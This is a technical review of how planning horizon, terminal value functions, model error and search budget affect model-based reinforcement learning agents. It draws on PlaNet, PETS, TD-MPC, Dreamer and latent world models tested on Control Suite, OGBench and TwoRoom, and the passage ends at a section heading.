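| Simulator, no terminal value | 210 | 850 |
| Simulator, terminal value | 820 | 900 |

At three steps, planning with the simulator yields barely more return than planning with the learned model, so model error matters little. Adding the terminal value raises the simulator's return from 210 to 820, so ignoring later reward loses 610 points. At 20 steps with a terminal value, switching from the learned model to the simulator adds 250 points, which is the return lost to model error.

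Testing for search difficulty requires one more run with the simulator, in which the planner tries ten times as many candidate plans. If the score rises from 900 to 960, the original search was missing good plans.

In this example, cutting the plan from 20 steps to 3 raises the ordinary agent's return by 150 points but lowers the return with a perfect model by 80. The shorter plan does better only because the model is inaccurate, so the benefit of shortening it would probably shrink as the model improved. The causes also interact, so the differences in return may not add up to the total change.

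Lutter and colleagues compared learned models with the simulator, using plans without a terminal value. On every robot except the humanoid, planning with the best learned models earned only slightly less reward than planning with the simulator, so model error made little difference there.

A check that takes less compute is to have the model rank a fixed set of plans. *HaM-World* took 600 situations from four tasks and had two learned models score the same 64 action sequences in each, then used the simulator to find the true ranking. The paper's model picked the best sequence 33% of the time, compared with 15% for the paper's version of TD-MPC2 and under 2% for a random choice. Search did not affect this result, because both models received the same candidates. Repeating the check with plans of several lengths would show the length at which a model stops ranking them well.

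The planning horizon can still matter when an agent uses a terminal value. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared horizons of 1, 5 and 9 steps in an agent that adds a learned value to each plan and overrides dangerous actions with a safety mechanism. The five-step agent earned much more reward and needed far fewer overrides than the one-step agent. The nine-step agent eventually performed the same as the five-step agent.

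### Tasks that need foresight

A task can show how much a short horizon hurts performance only if some consequences of an action arrive late. In Cheetah Run, the reward depends on the robot's current speed, so a motor command has much of its effect on reward within a few steps. A quick way to check a task is to run a planner that looks one step ahead and has no terminal value. If it scores close to the best agent, the task is reactive and should serve only as a control. Hamrick and colleagues doubted in 2020 that popular benchmarks require much planning.

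OGBench is a suite of simulated tasks in which robots cross mazes, move cubes and solve puzzles. Agents learn from fixed recordings, without practising in the environment. *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the suite as a test of long-horizon reasoning, combining several goals and "stitching", which means joining parts of different recorded trajectories into a new route. Its tasks are generally harder than those of the older suite D4RL, whose standard tasks have been saturated since 2024, according to *What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?* (2026).

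The choice of tasks within OGBench can reverse a conclusion. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (Chung, Lee and Oh, 2026) compares several ways of training value functions while keeping most other settings the same. The paper's own method predicts the state n steps ahead directly, which avoids feeding the model its own predictions. The table gives average success rates.

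| Source of the value function's training targets | 50 standard tasks | 25 long-horizon tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One recorded step | 35% | 5% |
| Longer recorded trajectories | 52% | 13% |
| Rollouts of a one-step model | 45% | 5% |
| Direct prediction n steps ahead | 55% | 22% |

Using rollouts of an ordinary one-step model instead of single recorded steps improved performance by ten points on the standard tasks. The improvement disappeared on the long-horizon tasks, even though the agents had ten times as much data there.

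Low scores on these tasks can reflect a body that is hard to model or control rather than a lack of foresight. In the giant humanoid maze, learning from recorded trajectories succeeded 46% of the time and the best model-based method only 10%, and Chung and colleagues suggest that such a complex body is still hard to model. Testing the same robot in mazes of different sizes helps separate the effect of distance from that of body control. Another option is to use a body that is trivial to control, such as a single moving point. Even with that body, the best of 13 methods in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) reached only 71% in a large maze.

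As of 2026, agents have saturated only some of OGBench. *Q-Learning with Scalar Adjoint Matching* (Dong, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports an average success rate of 75% on 50 tasks, up from 68% for the strongest earlier method in its comparison. The paper's agent solves the 3×3 puzzle every time. It succeeds 94% of the time in the medium humanoid maze but 54% in the large one, and 91% in the large ant maze but 62% in the giant one. The hardest tasks may not stay hard for long, because success on a four-cube task rose from 19% with the best earlier method to 54% with the new one.

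This agent has no world model and does not plan when it acts. It accounts for future rewards through a value function, so a task can require a long objective horizon without a long plan. OGBench is therefore well suited to testing shorter objectives. A test of shorter plans on the same tasks might show almost no loss in performance if the value function is good enough.

Minecraft has much longer episodes, but its intermediate rewards make it a weak test of a long objective. A stricter version would reward only the final diamond. The agent would then need a discount factor of around 0.9999, which gives a reward 24,000 steps away about 9% of its full weight.

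### Seeds, computing cost and latency

Training is partly random, so researchers repeat it with different random seeds. The number of seeds a test needs depends on how small a loss it should detect. If returns vary between seeds with standard deviation s, and each horizon gets n newly trained agents, the difference between two average returns has a standard error of s√(2/n). For a loss of d to be at least two standard errors, we need

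n ≥ 8(s/d)²

The HaM-World agent scored 184.4 on Cheetah Run with a standard deviation of 8.4. Detecting a 5% loss there takes 7 seeds per horizon, and detecting a 2% loss takes 42. The HaM-World paper's version of TD-MPC2 averaged 105 on Reacher Easy, where an arm reaches for a target, with a standard deviation of 52. Detecting a 5% loss there would take almost 800 seeds per horizon. Testing several horizons on the same trained agents takes fewer seeds, because much of the variation between seeds cancels out.

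Most papers use three to five seeds, which is enough to detect only large effects. Mondal and colleagues used five per task. They reported the mean of the middle half of the runs, which a single failed run can't distort much, and computed confidence intervals by resampling.

Return also doesn't reflect how long planning takes, because a simulator normally waits while the agent plans. The HaM-World agent needs about 25 milliseconds per decision with six-step plans. If longer plans raise that to 85 milliseconds, a real robot has to act less often or on older observations. Tests should therefore report planning time and, for retrained agents, the compute used for training.

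### How confounds show up in the results

A fixed number of candidate plans puts long horizons at a disadvantage. Suppose a planner has three possible actions at each step and tries 768 sequences. It could in principle check all 729 six-step sequences, but there are about 3.5 billion 20-step sequences. Return then falls as the horizon grows, much as it would with a bad model, but this fall also appears with the true simulator and shrinks when the planner gets more candidates. Holding total computation constant makes the disadvantage worse, because the number of predicted steps in 768 six-step sequences is enough for only 230 sequences of 20 steps.

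Another problem is tuning the horizon for one method and applying it to the rest. The tuned method then runs at its best horizon, while the others may be planning well beyond theirs. Lutter and colleagues tuned their planner on the true simulator, so their comparison may overstate how much model error hurts performance, since an inaccurate model would probably have done better with shorter plans. Mondal and colleagues gave each method its own horizon, 20 steps for one and 5 for the other. This is fairer, but their main comparison can't show whether the new model or the longer horizon produced the gain. Reporting each method's performance across the full range of horizons avoids both problems.

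Shortening the horizon only at test time can understate how much performance depends on long plans. An agent that trains with 20-step plans may collect better data and learn a better value function, which still helps when its plans are cut to three steps. A performance curve that is nearly flat across horizons at test time but much steeper after retraining suggests this confound. Test-time sweeps can also overstate the loss, because the value function may estimate the return of an agent that keeps making long plans, and those estimates are too high once the plans are shortened.

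A curve may also be flat because the task is too easy or too hard. If every horizon solves a task 100% of the time, as could easily happen on OGBench's 3×3 puzzle, the task can't show that one is better. The same is true if nearly every attempt fails. On a 4×4 puzzle with noisy data, all five methods that Chung and colleagues compared succeeded between 0% and 4% of the time. Tasks are most informative when the best horizon scores somewhere in the middle.

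### The HaM-World sweep

In a simple test, *HaM-World* varied only the planner's horizon after training agents for 100,000 environment steps with six-step plans. At each decision, the planner scored 128 candidate plans in each of six rounds and added a terminal value to each score. The losses in the table are relative to the best horizon for each task.

| Task | Return at 6 steps (default) | Best return | Return at 20 steps | Loss at 6 steps | Loss at 20 steps | Planning time at 20 steps |
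|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole Swingup | 58.9 | 63.6 (12 steps) | 61.7 | 7.4% | 3.0% | 4.61× |
| Cheetah Run | 184.4 | 196.2 (14 steps) | 168.1 | 6.0% | 14.3% | 3.31× |
| Finger Spin | 254.0 | 254.0 (6 steps) | 36.0 | 0% | 85.8% | 3.24× |
| Reacher Easy | 150.6 | 150.6 (6 steps) | 126.0 | 0% | 16.3% | 3.31× |

The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on every task. At 20 steps, return fell below the default on three tasks, by 8.8% on Cheetah Run, 16.3% on Reacher Easy and 85.8% on Finger Spin, while planning on those tasks took 3.2 to 3.3 times as long. Planning time increased most on Cartpole Swingup, where it was 4.6 times as long and return was 4.8% above the default.

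The collapse on Finger Spin is too large to be chance, but the gains from 12 and 14 steps are less certain. They were 4.7 points on Cartpole and 11.8 on Cheetah, while the standard deviations across the three seeds were 3.8 and 8.4. The table has no error bars for the other horizons, and picking the highest of several noisy results tends to exaggerate the gain.

The sweep also doesn't show why long plans did worse. The number of candidates stayed the same as plans got longer, so the search became harder. Cartpole has one motor command per step and Cheetah has six, so a 20-step plan contains 20 numbers for Cartpole and 120 for Cheetah. This fits the better result on Cartpole. But Finger Spin has only two commands per step and lost far more than Cheetah, so the size of the search can't be the whole explanation.

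Model error probably contributed. Between 7 and 20 steps, the model's prediction error grew 4.6-fold on Finger Spin and 3.4- to 3.8-fold on the other tasks. The model had also been trained on sequences of only eight steps, much shorter than a 20-step plan. Running the sweep on the true simulator would have separated the effect of model error from that of the search problem.

An agent might do much better with 20-step plans if it were retrained for them, or if it had more experience and a more accurate model. The result may not apply to other agents either, because the sweep covers one model and one type of planner. On Finger Spin, the prediction error of the paper's TD-MPC2 grew by 12% between 3 and 20 steps, while HaM-World's grew 16-fold. TD-MPC2 might therefore lose less performance with longer plans, although its error started higher.

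The main gap in the table is the lack of returns for horizons below six steps. The table shows that the default is often close to the best length and that much longer plans can do harm, but not how much return the agent would lose at three steps or one. Every run also included the terminal value, so the agent took rewards beyond the end of the plan into account at every horizon in the table. With the agent's discount factor of 0.99 and constant rewards, the terminal value would supply 94% of a six-step plan's score and 82% of a 20-step plan's.

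## Planners that ignore everything beyond the horizon

The planner in the HaM-World sweep always added a terminal value, so it took later rewards into account even in its shortest plans. Planners without this term add up the predicted reward over H steps, or measure how close a plan gets to a goal, and ignore whatever comes afterwards. Shortening the plan also removes later outcomes from their objective, so performance can fall much more.

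### How the cross-entropy method finds a plan

PlaNet searches for plans with the cross-entropy method, using ten rounds of 1,000 candidates each. The method treats a plan as a list of numbers. The Control Suite's cheetah has six motor commands, so a 12-step plan for it contains 72 numbers. Each number is drawn from its own normal distribution, which starts with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After every round, the planner updates the mean and standard deviation of each distribution to match the best 100 plans. After the last round, it executes the mean action for the first step.

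At the next decision, PlaNet restarts its search from mean 0 instead of reusing its old plan, which helps it avoid getting stuck on a plan that is only locally best. Hafner and colleagues compared this search, which uses the cross-entropy method, with taking the best of 1,000 random plans. The cross-entropy method earned more reward on all six tasks, but it also examined ten times as many plans.

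Good plans are harder to find this way when they are longer, even with a perfect model. Suppose every number in a plan contributes equally to the total reward and higher numbers are always better. In the first round, the best tenth of the plans have totals that average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean. In a plan of n numbers, each number averages only 1.755/√n standard deviations above its own mean. For the cheetah, that is 0.25 with an 8-step plan (48 numbers) and 0.16 with a 20-step plan (120 numbers). Chance alone moves the average of the 100 plans kept by about 0.1, so much of the shift in the longer plan is noise. Drawing 10,000 plans and keeping 1,000 would cut the noise to about 0.03.

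### PlaNet with a perfect model

In the PlaNet paper, Hafner and colleagues tested this on the cheetah, using the true simulator in place of the learned model. They varied the horizon, the number of candidate plans, the number of search rounds and how many plans the search kept. Scores ranged from 132 to 837. A horizon of 6 steps was too short, about 8 steps worked best, and much longer horizons lowered the score again. Since the simulator made no errors, they attributed this decline to the larger search space. More candidates and more rounds tended to help.

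The drop between 8 steps and 6 matters more to anyone thinking of shortening a plan. With PlaNet's usual four repeats per action, the shorter plan removes only 8 of 32 environment steps, but the planner has no value function to account for the reward in those steps.

PlaNet planned 12 steps ahead on every task. The table compares it with the same planner running on the true simulator and with D4PG, a model-free algorithm that learned from images. PlaNet trained for 1,000 episodes and D4PG for 100,000. The maximum score is 1,000.

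| Task | D4PG | PlaNet | 12-step planning with the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole Swingup | 862 | 821 | 850 |
| Reacher Easy | 967 | 832 | 964 |
| Cheetah Run | 524 | 662 | 656 |
| Finger Spin | 985 | 700 | 825 |
| Cup Catch | 980 | 930 | 993 |
| Walker Walk | 968 | 951 | 994 |
| Average | 881 | 816 | 880 |

On average, a planner that looks 12 steps ahead with a perfect model performs as well as an algorithm trained to maximise long-term reward. This average understates the effect of the 12-step limit because it combines two large differences in opposite directions.

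On Cheetah Run the planner beat D4PG by 132 points, mostly because D4PG did badly. With its default settings, the planner also fell 181 points short of the 837 that the sweep showed was possible, which the comparison with D4PG doesn't show.

On Finger Spin the planner scored 160 points less than D4PG, which reached 985. The planner therefore lost at least 16% of the achievable score with no model error. The table doesn't show how much of this loss came from the 12-step limit and how much from an imperfect search. Running the same task with ten times as many candidates would have helped to separate the two. Twelve planner steps cover 24 environment steps on both Finger Spin and Walker Walk, but the planner came within 6 points of the maximum on Walker Walk, so the length of the horizon in time can't fully explain the loss.

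Hafner and colleagues described planning with the simulator as an estimated upper bound on performance. That is reasonable for PlaNet's planner at these settings, but D4PG scored higher on three of the six tasks. The average difference of 64 points between PlaNet and planning with the simulator therefore measures the loss from using a learned model, but not what both planners lose by looking only 12 steps ahead.

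### The planning horizon dilemma

PETS, which Chua, Calandra and colleagues introduced in 2018, is an older planner of the same type. It also uses the cross-entropy method, but it runs each plan through an ensemble of neural networks, so a plan has to score well under more than one model. Its plans were 25 to 30 steps long. Unlike PlaNet, it worked from a short list of positions and velocities instead of camera images.

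In *Benchmarking Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Wang, Bao and colleagues compared PETS with many other methods and found that looking further ahead often lowered the score when the number of candidate plans stayed the same. They called this the "planning horizon dilemma". Horizons of 20 to 40 steps worked best, both for learned models and for the true simulator. They too put this down to the size of the search space.

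These figures are consistent with PlaNet's best horizon of about 8, because the step sizes and search budgets differ. Lutter and colleagues, who tuned their planner on the simulator, used horizons of 19 to 125 steps, depending on the robot.

### Rewards and falls beyond the plan

*Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control*, which introduced TD-MPC, includes a baseline that plans with the true simulator and no terminal value. This baseline looked 10 steps ahead, twice as far as TD-MPC, and used 200 candidate action sequences over four rounds. It did well on locomotion tasks but failed on tasks with sparse rewards.

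Locomotion tasks give a reward at every step, so even a short plan shows whether the robot is moving the right way. With a sparse reward, all the candidate plans usually have the same total of zero. The search then keeps an arbitrary set of them and gains no information. A terminal value would break the tie by favoring plans whose final states are closer to a reward.

PlaNet's results show that planners can handle sparse rewards if the reward is close enough. On Cup Catch, which gives a reward only once the ball is in the cup, 12-step planning with the simulator scored 993. It also used a much larger search than the TD-MPC baseline, with 120,000 simulated steps per decision against 8,000. If one random plan in 5,000 reached the reward, a first round of 1,000 candidates would have an 18% chance of including such a plan, and a first round of 200 only 4%. The baseline therefore probably failed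 partly because of its 10-step horizon and partly because of its smaller search.

A dense reward can also mislead a short-horizon planner if a plan that earns more now leads to trouble later. In *Adaptive Online Planning for Continual Lifelong Learning*, Lu, Mordatch and Abbeel (2019) studied this with a hopping robot that earns reward for matching a target speed. It can match the speed by pitching forward, and then fall over. In their setting nobody resets the robot after a fall, so it has to get up by itself.

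One experiment ranked all the candidate plans from a single round of planning by the reward each would earn over a much longer simulation. It then ranked the same plans by their reward over only the first step, the first two steps, and so on up to 80. The model was exact and the candidates were the same each time, so neither model error nor search could affect the comparison. Short horizons put the plans in the wrong order, and the ranking was approximately right only near 80 steps.

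The figure of 80 comes from a single round of planning on one robot, so it is only an illustration. The paper's overall scores are better evidence. Two of the planners simulated the same number of steps, one with a learned terminal value and one without. When the target speed changed during the robot's lifetime, the hopper's average reward per step was 0.57 with the terminal value and −0.48 without it. Giving the planner without a terminal value more than twice as much search raised its reward only to −0.30. The terminal value made almost no difference on a humanoid (1.85 against 1.86) or a four-legged robot (4.29 against 4.32).

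With a perfect model in every case, ignoring reward beyond the horizon did little harm on two of the robots but ruined performance on the third, the hopper. An average over the three would be a poor guide to performance on the hopper.

### Planning towards a picture of the goal

Many recent planners do without rewards altogether. The user supplies an image of the desired outcome, an encoder turns it into a list of numbers, and the planner looks for actions that bring the predicted state close to it. DINO-WM (2024) and V-JEPA 2-AC (2025) do this with pretrained encoders, which learned from large collections of images or video before anyone trained the predictor. LeWorldModel (2026) trains its encoder and predictor together. Its planner minimises the squared distance

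‖ẑ_T − z_goal‖²

where ẑ_T is the encoded state that the model predicts for the end of the plan and z_goal is the encoded goal image.

This score includes no estimate of what happens after the plan ends. Using it to choose plans implicitly assumes that a state closer to the goal in the encoder's representation will take fewer further steps to reach the goal. The assumption hardly matters when the plan is long enough to reach the goal, but the quality of the chosen plan depends on it when the goal is further away.

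LeWorldModel plans 5 steps ahead, and each step lasts 5 environment steps, so its horizon is 25 environment steps. Its search uses 300 candidates and 30 rounds. In TwoRoom, one of the test environments, an agent moves around two rooms with a door between them. In a reproduction of LeWorldModel, the planner reached 94% of goals 25 steps away and 26% of goals 100 steps away. With the original weights, it reached 14% of the goals 100 steps away.

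V-JEPA 2-AC shows a similar decline in a different test. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, used recordings of a real robot arm to check whether the model scored the recorded actions above random ones, using five-step rollouts. It did when the target was one step ahead, but was close to chance at ten steps. The recordings came from a different robot setup than the model's training data, which probably made the task harder. The test also didn't involve controlling a robot.

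### The case against the planning objective

Singh (2026) argues in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* that, for LeWorldModel, these failures do not come from prediction errors building up on the way to a distant goal, though that would be a natural explanation. He used published weights without retraining and ran every experiment on a laptop processor.

Singh first tested the model by rolling it forward on recorded actions and dividing its error by the error of a guess that nothing moves. The ratio was 7% after one planner step, 9% after five and 19% after fifteen. Fifteen planner steps are 75 environment steps, so the model could predict about three times as far ahead as the planner's horizon of 25 environment steps.

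Next, Singh checked whether distance between encoded images reflects distance in the rooms. He encoded images of known positions and compared every pair.

| True distance | Average distance between encodings |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.9 |
| 20–40 | 18.5 |
| 40–60 | 19.7 |
| 80–100 | 20.6 |
| 100–120 | 20.7 |
| 150–300 | 19.9 |

The encoded distance rises quickly at first, is almost flat beyond 80 units, and falls slightly beyond about 120. A planner far from its goal therefore gets nearly the same score wherever it goes, and moving away can improve the score. Consistent with this, the planner ended further from the goal than it began in 26 of its 37 failures on distant goals.

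A linear formula could recover the positions from the encodings with an average error of 1.7 units, so the encoder had preserved this information, but the squared distance made poor use of it.

Singh then changed only the score, testing two replacements. The first decodes the position from each encoding and measures the distance between positions. For the second, he trained a small network on pairs of frames from the same recorded episode to estimate how many steps separate two states. Each result in the table covers 50 attempts.

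| Weights | Steps to goal | Original score | Decoded position | Estimated steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | 25 | 94% | 92% | 98% |
| Reproduction | 100 | 26% | 88% | 98% |
| Original | 100 | 14% | 70% | 34% |

With the reproduction's weights, the estimated-steps score eliminated the performance loss on distant goals, even though the planner still looked only five steps ahead. This score did better than decoded position because it took the wall into account. For pairs of positions the same distance apart, its cost was about 24% higher when the wall was between them, while the original score's cost was about 4% lower.

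The estimated number of steps to the goal is a value function with its sign reversed, because if every step before the goal earns a reward of −1, the undiscounted return is minus the number of steps remaining. The network learns how long the recorded behaviour took, which may differ from the fastest route, but the planner uses this estimate as other planners use a terminal value. Singh's fix replaces a poor proxy for the remaining steps with a learned estimate. His result therefore supports using short plans with a terminal value, but it doesn't support ignoring what happens after the plan ends.

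Results with the original weights show that the repair is limited by prediction quality, which does matter once the score depends on a learned network. Singh's network was trained on encodings of real images, but the planner gives it predicted ones. With the less accurate original predictor, the network's error was 74% higher on predicted encodings than on real ones. Training on both kinds cut the difference to 11%, but success still reached only 34%.

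### Weaknesses in the argument

The rollout test alone is weaker evidence than it looks, because it used recorded actions, and a planner tends to find actions whose outcomes the model predicts wrongly. The result after the repair is much better evidence, because the planner chose its own actions and reached 98% of the goals with the same predictor.

Singh's conclusion that planning no longer depends on the horizon is too strong. A goal "100 steps away" is 100 steps along the recorded path, which was indirect. The repaired planner typically arrived in 24 to 49 steps, so its 25-step rollout covered at least half the route. The experiment doesn't show what would happen with a goal ten rollouts away.

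He also claims that, across four sets of weights, success on distant goals rises as the encoded distance improves and falls as one-step predictions become more accurate. The first claim holds, but only for four models with one training run each. The second doesn't fit his figures, because the original weights had both a higher prediction error than the main reproduction (0.410 against 0.116) and a lower success rate (14% against 26%).

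TwoRoom is a simple two-dimensional environment. Alrasheed and colleagues provide a harder test with 16 simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening a door or pushing an object. Their planner predicts five steps ahead and scores each plan by the smallest distance between any predicted state and the target. They ran it with a model built on V-JEPA 2.1, a pretrained video encoder, and again with the true simulator.

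| | Target 5 steps ahead | Target 20 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Learned model | 76% | 40% |
| True simulator | 92% | 41% |

A perfect model hardly helped with the distant target. This supports Singh's main point and extends it, because the simulator runs used the true distance of the robot's hand and the objects, which doesn't go flat the way LeWorldModel's encodings do. Physical distance fails instead because a robot may have to move its gripper away from the target position before it can grasp something, and a five-step plan that makes this detour scores worse than one that doesn't. In one ranking test on closing a drawer, about 75% of random action sequences got a better five-step score than an expert's.

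Longer plans were reliable at greater distances than five-step plans. Using a predictor 81 times larger or training on longer rollouts did not extend the distance at which five-step plans were reliable. The next table gives results for eight of the tasks, with the target 20 steps ahead.

| | 5-step plans | 20-step plans, same computation | 20-step plans, four times the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
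| Learned model | 17% | 29% | 37% |
| True simulator | 4% | 46% | 55% |

The scoring method stayed the same within each row, so the problem can be fixed either by making the plan long enough to reach the target or by using a score that measures progress towards it. The table also shows that the predictor matters, a factor Singh's experiments leave out. At 20 steps the simulator did much better than the learned model, but prediction error may explain only part of the difference because the two rows use different distance measures.

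Longer plans also performed better for the same amount of computation in a more realistic test, where the planner received only an image of the finished task. Success across all 16 tasks was 30% with 5-step plans and 47% with 30-step plans. The 5-step planner reached 76% when it was given targets from an expert demonstration, always five steps ahead. But such targets have to come from somewhere, and in this experiment they came from an expert that had already solved the same episode, so the long-range planning was done before the planner started.

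Singh's repair may not carry over directly to other settings. Alrasheed and colleagues also tried learned scores, trained on demonstrations, but plain distance between encodings worked at least as well for controlling the robot. Their networks may have had the same trouble with predicted states as Singh's did on the original weights, but this is a guess. So far, the evidence for a large gain from a learned score comes only from TwoRoom.

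### Is the search at fault instead?

*IMWM (2026)* reaches a different diagnosis, partly from the same environment. Replacing the learned model with the true simulator lowered success on Two-Room from 87.7% to 85.5%, but raised it from 66.2% to 76.8% on a cube-moving task from OGBench. Like Singh, the paper concludes that the predictor was not the main problem, but it attributes the failures to the search. When the candidates included plans that reached the goal, the distance score almost always ranked one of them first. The planner failed because often none of the candidates reached the goal. Adding an "intuition model" to address this raised success to about 99% on Two-Room and about 95% on the cube task.

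The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. A plan can reach the goal only if the goal is within range, and Singh found that encoded distance works reasonably well at close range. *IMWM*'s ranking result therefore provides little evidence about goals that no five-step plan can reach, where Singh's score goes flat. The higher baseline success in *IMWM* suggests that most of its goals were closer than Singh's distant ones.

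Searching more candidates doesn't make up for a short plan and a poor score, at least on the hardest robot-arm tasks. When Alrasheed and colleagues gave their planner ten times as many candidates on three tasks it had always failed, it still failed all 60 attempts.

Scoring a fixed set of candidate plans would separate the two explanations more cleanly. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning (2026)* runs such a test in TwoRoom and three other environments. It compares the physical error of the best-scoring plan with the smallest error in the set, so a failure to find good plans can't affect the result. To settle the dispute, the test would have to include plans towards goals well beyond the horizon and judge them by the real number of steps remaining.

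## Dreamer: policies trained on imagined trajectories

Dreamer addresses the main weakness of PlaNet's planner, which ignores all reward beyond its 12-step plans. It keeps the same type of world model, adds a value function that estimates later reward, and replaces the search over plans with a policy trained on trajectories the model generates. Removing only the value function gives a fairly direct test of how much it contributes.

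### Training inside the model

The original Dreamer alternates between playing one episode and running 100 rounds of training. In each round, the world model learns from a batch of recorded sequences, and the policy then acts inside the model for 15 steps from every state in those sequences. During these rollouts, the model predicts latent states, which are compact summaries of the situation, instead of images, so running thousands of rollouts at once takes little compute.

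The rollouts are used to train two networks, the actor (the policy) and the critic (the value function). The agent estimates the return from every imagined state, moves the critic's output towards that estimate, and adjusts the actor to raise the estimates. The original version calculates how a small change to the action at step 3, for example, would affect the predicted reward at step 10, and uses this gradient to improve the actor. The world model stays fixed during this stage, so the actor can't raise its score by changing the model to predict higher rewards.

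### The λ-return

Let G_n be the estimate of an imagined state's return that uses n predicted rewards and then the value function (the n-step return with a terminal value). The λ-return is a weighted average of these estimates for every n up to the rollout length H:

R^λ = (1−λ) · (G₁ + λG₂ + … + λ^(H−2) · G_(H−1)) + λ^(H−1) · G_H

The weights add up to 1. Setting λ to 0 leaves only the one-step estimate G₁, and setting it to 1 leaves only the full-length estimate G_H. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an equivalent formula that is easier to program. It starts from R_H = V(s_H) at the end of the rollout and works backwards:

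R_t = r_t + γ · [(1−λ) · V(s_(t+1)) + λ · R_(t+1)]

Here is an example with three steps and γ = 0.9. The predicted rewards are 0, 0 and 1, and the critic values the three predicted states at 2, 4 and 10.

| Estimate | Calculation | Result | Weight, λ = 0.5 | Weight, λ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | 0.9 × 2 | 1.80 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| G₂ | 0.81 × 4 | 3.24 | 0.25 | 0.0475 |
| G₃ | 0.81 × 1 + 0.729 × 10 | 8.10 | 0.25 | 0.9025 |
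| λ-return | | | 3.74 | 7.55 |

The critic assigns a high value to the third state but has not yet learned that the first two lead to it. The three-step estimate carries this information back to the starting state in a single update, while the one-step estimate misses it. If the value of 10 is wrong, the three-step estimate carries back the error too. Dreamer uses λ = 0.95, which gives most of the weight to the longest estimate when rollouts are short.

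The same setting limits the effect of longer rollouts. For the first state of a rollout, the λ-return switches from predicted rewards to the value function after an average of (1−λ^H)/(1−λ) steps, which stays below 20 when λ is 0.95.

| Rollout length | 5 | 10 | 15 | 25 | 50 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average switch (steps) | 4.5 | 8.0 | 10.7 | 14.5 | 18.5 | 19.2 |

Going from 15 to 64 steps makes the rollout more than four times as long but less than doubles the average number of predicted rewards in the estimate.

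### Removing the value function

In the 2019 paper, Hafner and colleagues compared the full Dreamer, Dreamer without a value function, and PlaNet at several horizon lengths on Control Suite tasks with camera images. The version without a value function trains its actor to maximise the sum of predicted rewards up to the end of the rollout, ignoring any later rewards.

With the value function, Dreamer's final score depended much less on the horizon, and it performed well even with short rollouts. The other two agents succeeded only on reactive tasks such as walking, where an action affects the reward almost at once. They did badly on tasks with delayed consequences, such as the hopper and the acrobot. The acrobot is a two-part pendulum, with a motor only at its middle joint, that has to swing back and forth to build up speed before it can point upwards. At a horizon of 20 steps, the full Dreamer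 beat both alternatives on 16 of 20 tasks and tied on the other four.

The agent without a value function is the more informative comparison because it shares Dreamer's world model and way of acting. In a 20-step rollout, it evaluates the first action on 20 steps of predicted reward but the last on only one. The same actor learns from all of these actions, so its effective horizon is about ten steps on average. This shorter horizon can't fully explain the agent's failures, because PlaNet evaluates every action over its full planning horizon and failed on the same kinds of task.

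### The average scores

In the paper's main benchmark runs, Dreamer averages 823 after five million environment steps, compared with 333 for PlaNet. These runs are separate from the horizon experiment but show the same split between tasks.

| Task | PlaNet | Dreamer |
|---|---|---|
| Walker Walk | 945 | 962 |
| Walker Run | 626 | 825 |
| Finger Spin | 495 | 499 |
| Hopper Stand | 6 | 924 |
| Hopper Hop | 0.4 | 369 |
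| Acrobot Swingup | 3 | 365 |
| Pendulum Swingup | 3 | 833 |
| Cartpole Swingup Sparse | 0.6 | 812 |

The 490-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of the value function, because Dreamer also acts with a trained policy, while PlaNet searches for a new plan at every step. Hafner and colleagues also reran PlaNet with each action repeated twice on every task, whereas the original varied the number of repeats by task. On Cartpole Swingup, this shortens a 12-step plan from 96 environment steps to 24, and the rerun scored 313, compared with 821 in the original paper. On Walker Walk, where both versions repeat actions twice, the rerun scored 945 and the original 951.

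This looks like a horizon effect, because it takes longer to tell whether an action was good with a swinging pole than with a walking robot. The evidence is only suggestive, because PlaNet's score on Finger Spin also fell, from 700 to 495, even though the number of repeats was the same. The rerun also had about five times as much experience, which should have raised its scores.

Dreamer also did slightly better than D4PG, the model-free algorithm from the PlaNet comparison. On the 18 tasks with scores for both, Dreamer averaged 814 and D4PG averaged 786, although D4PG had 20 times as much experience. On average, then, an agent with 15-step rollouts can match one that learns long-term reward directly. The main exception is again Finger Spin, where Dreamer scored 499 and D4PG scored 986.

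### What later versions changed

DreamerV2, introduced in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), represents each latent state with a set of discrete categories and was the first version of Dreamer to exceed human performance on Atari games. It kept the actor, the critic and the short rollouts. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023), which builds on DreamerV2, gives the usual horizon as 15 steps and explains that a short horizon avoids compounding errors that could harm the policy.

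Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues published DreamerV3 in *Nature* in 2025 under the title *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models*. It keeps the 15-step rollouts and λ = 0.95 but extends the objective horizon to 333 steps. The actor now learns with Reinforce, which doesn't need gradients through the world model. Training makes an imagined action more likely if it led to a higher λ-return than the critic expected, and less likely if the return was lower. The critic now learns from recorded rewards as well as imagined ones. The recorded rewards get less weight, but they keep the critic closer to what happens in the real environment.

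In their main ablations, Hafner and colleagues removed DreamerV3's stabilising techniques and learning signals one at a time and varied the model size and amount of training, but they did not vary the imagination horizon. DreamerV3's success on more than 150 tasks shows that a 15-step horizon works well with its value function, though a different length might work better.

Dreamer 4 replaces the recurrent world model with a transformer, a network that can use earlier frames directly. In Minecraft, its input includes the last 192 frames, or 9.6 seconds. It starts only one rollout from each recorded sequence, which leaves room for more varied sequences. Hafner and colleagues don't state the length of these rollouts or test different lengths, but they did work on reducing drift. The model predicts clean frames directly, and during a rollout it receives slightly corrupted versions of past frames,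 which makes it less sensitive to its own small errors. They compared the finished design with a version that predicts the direction from noise to the clean frame. On 20-second generated videos, direct prediction reduced a standard measure of the difference from real video from 124 to 57.

### How short rollouts lead to diamonds

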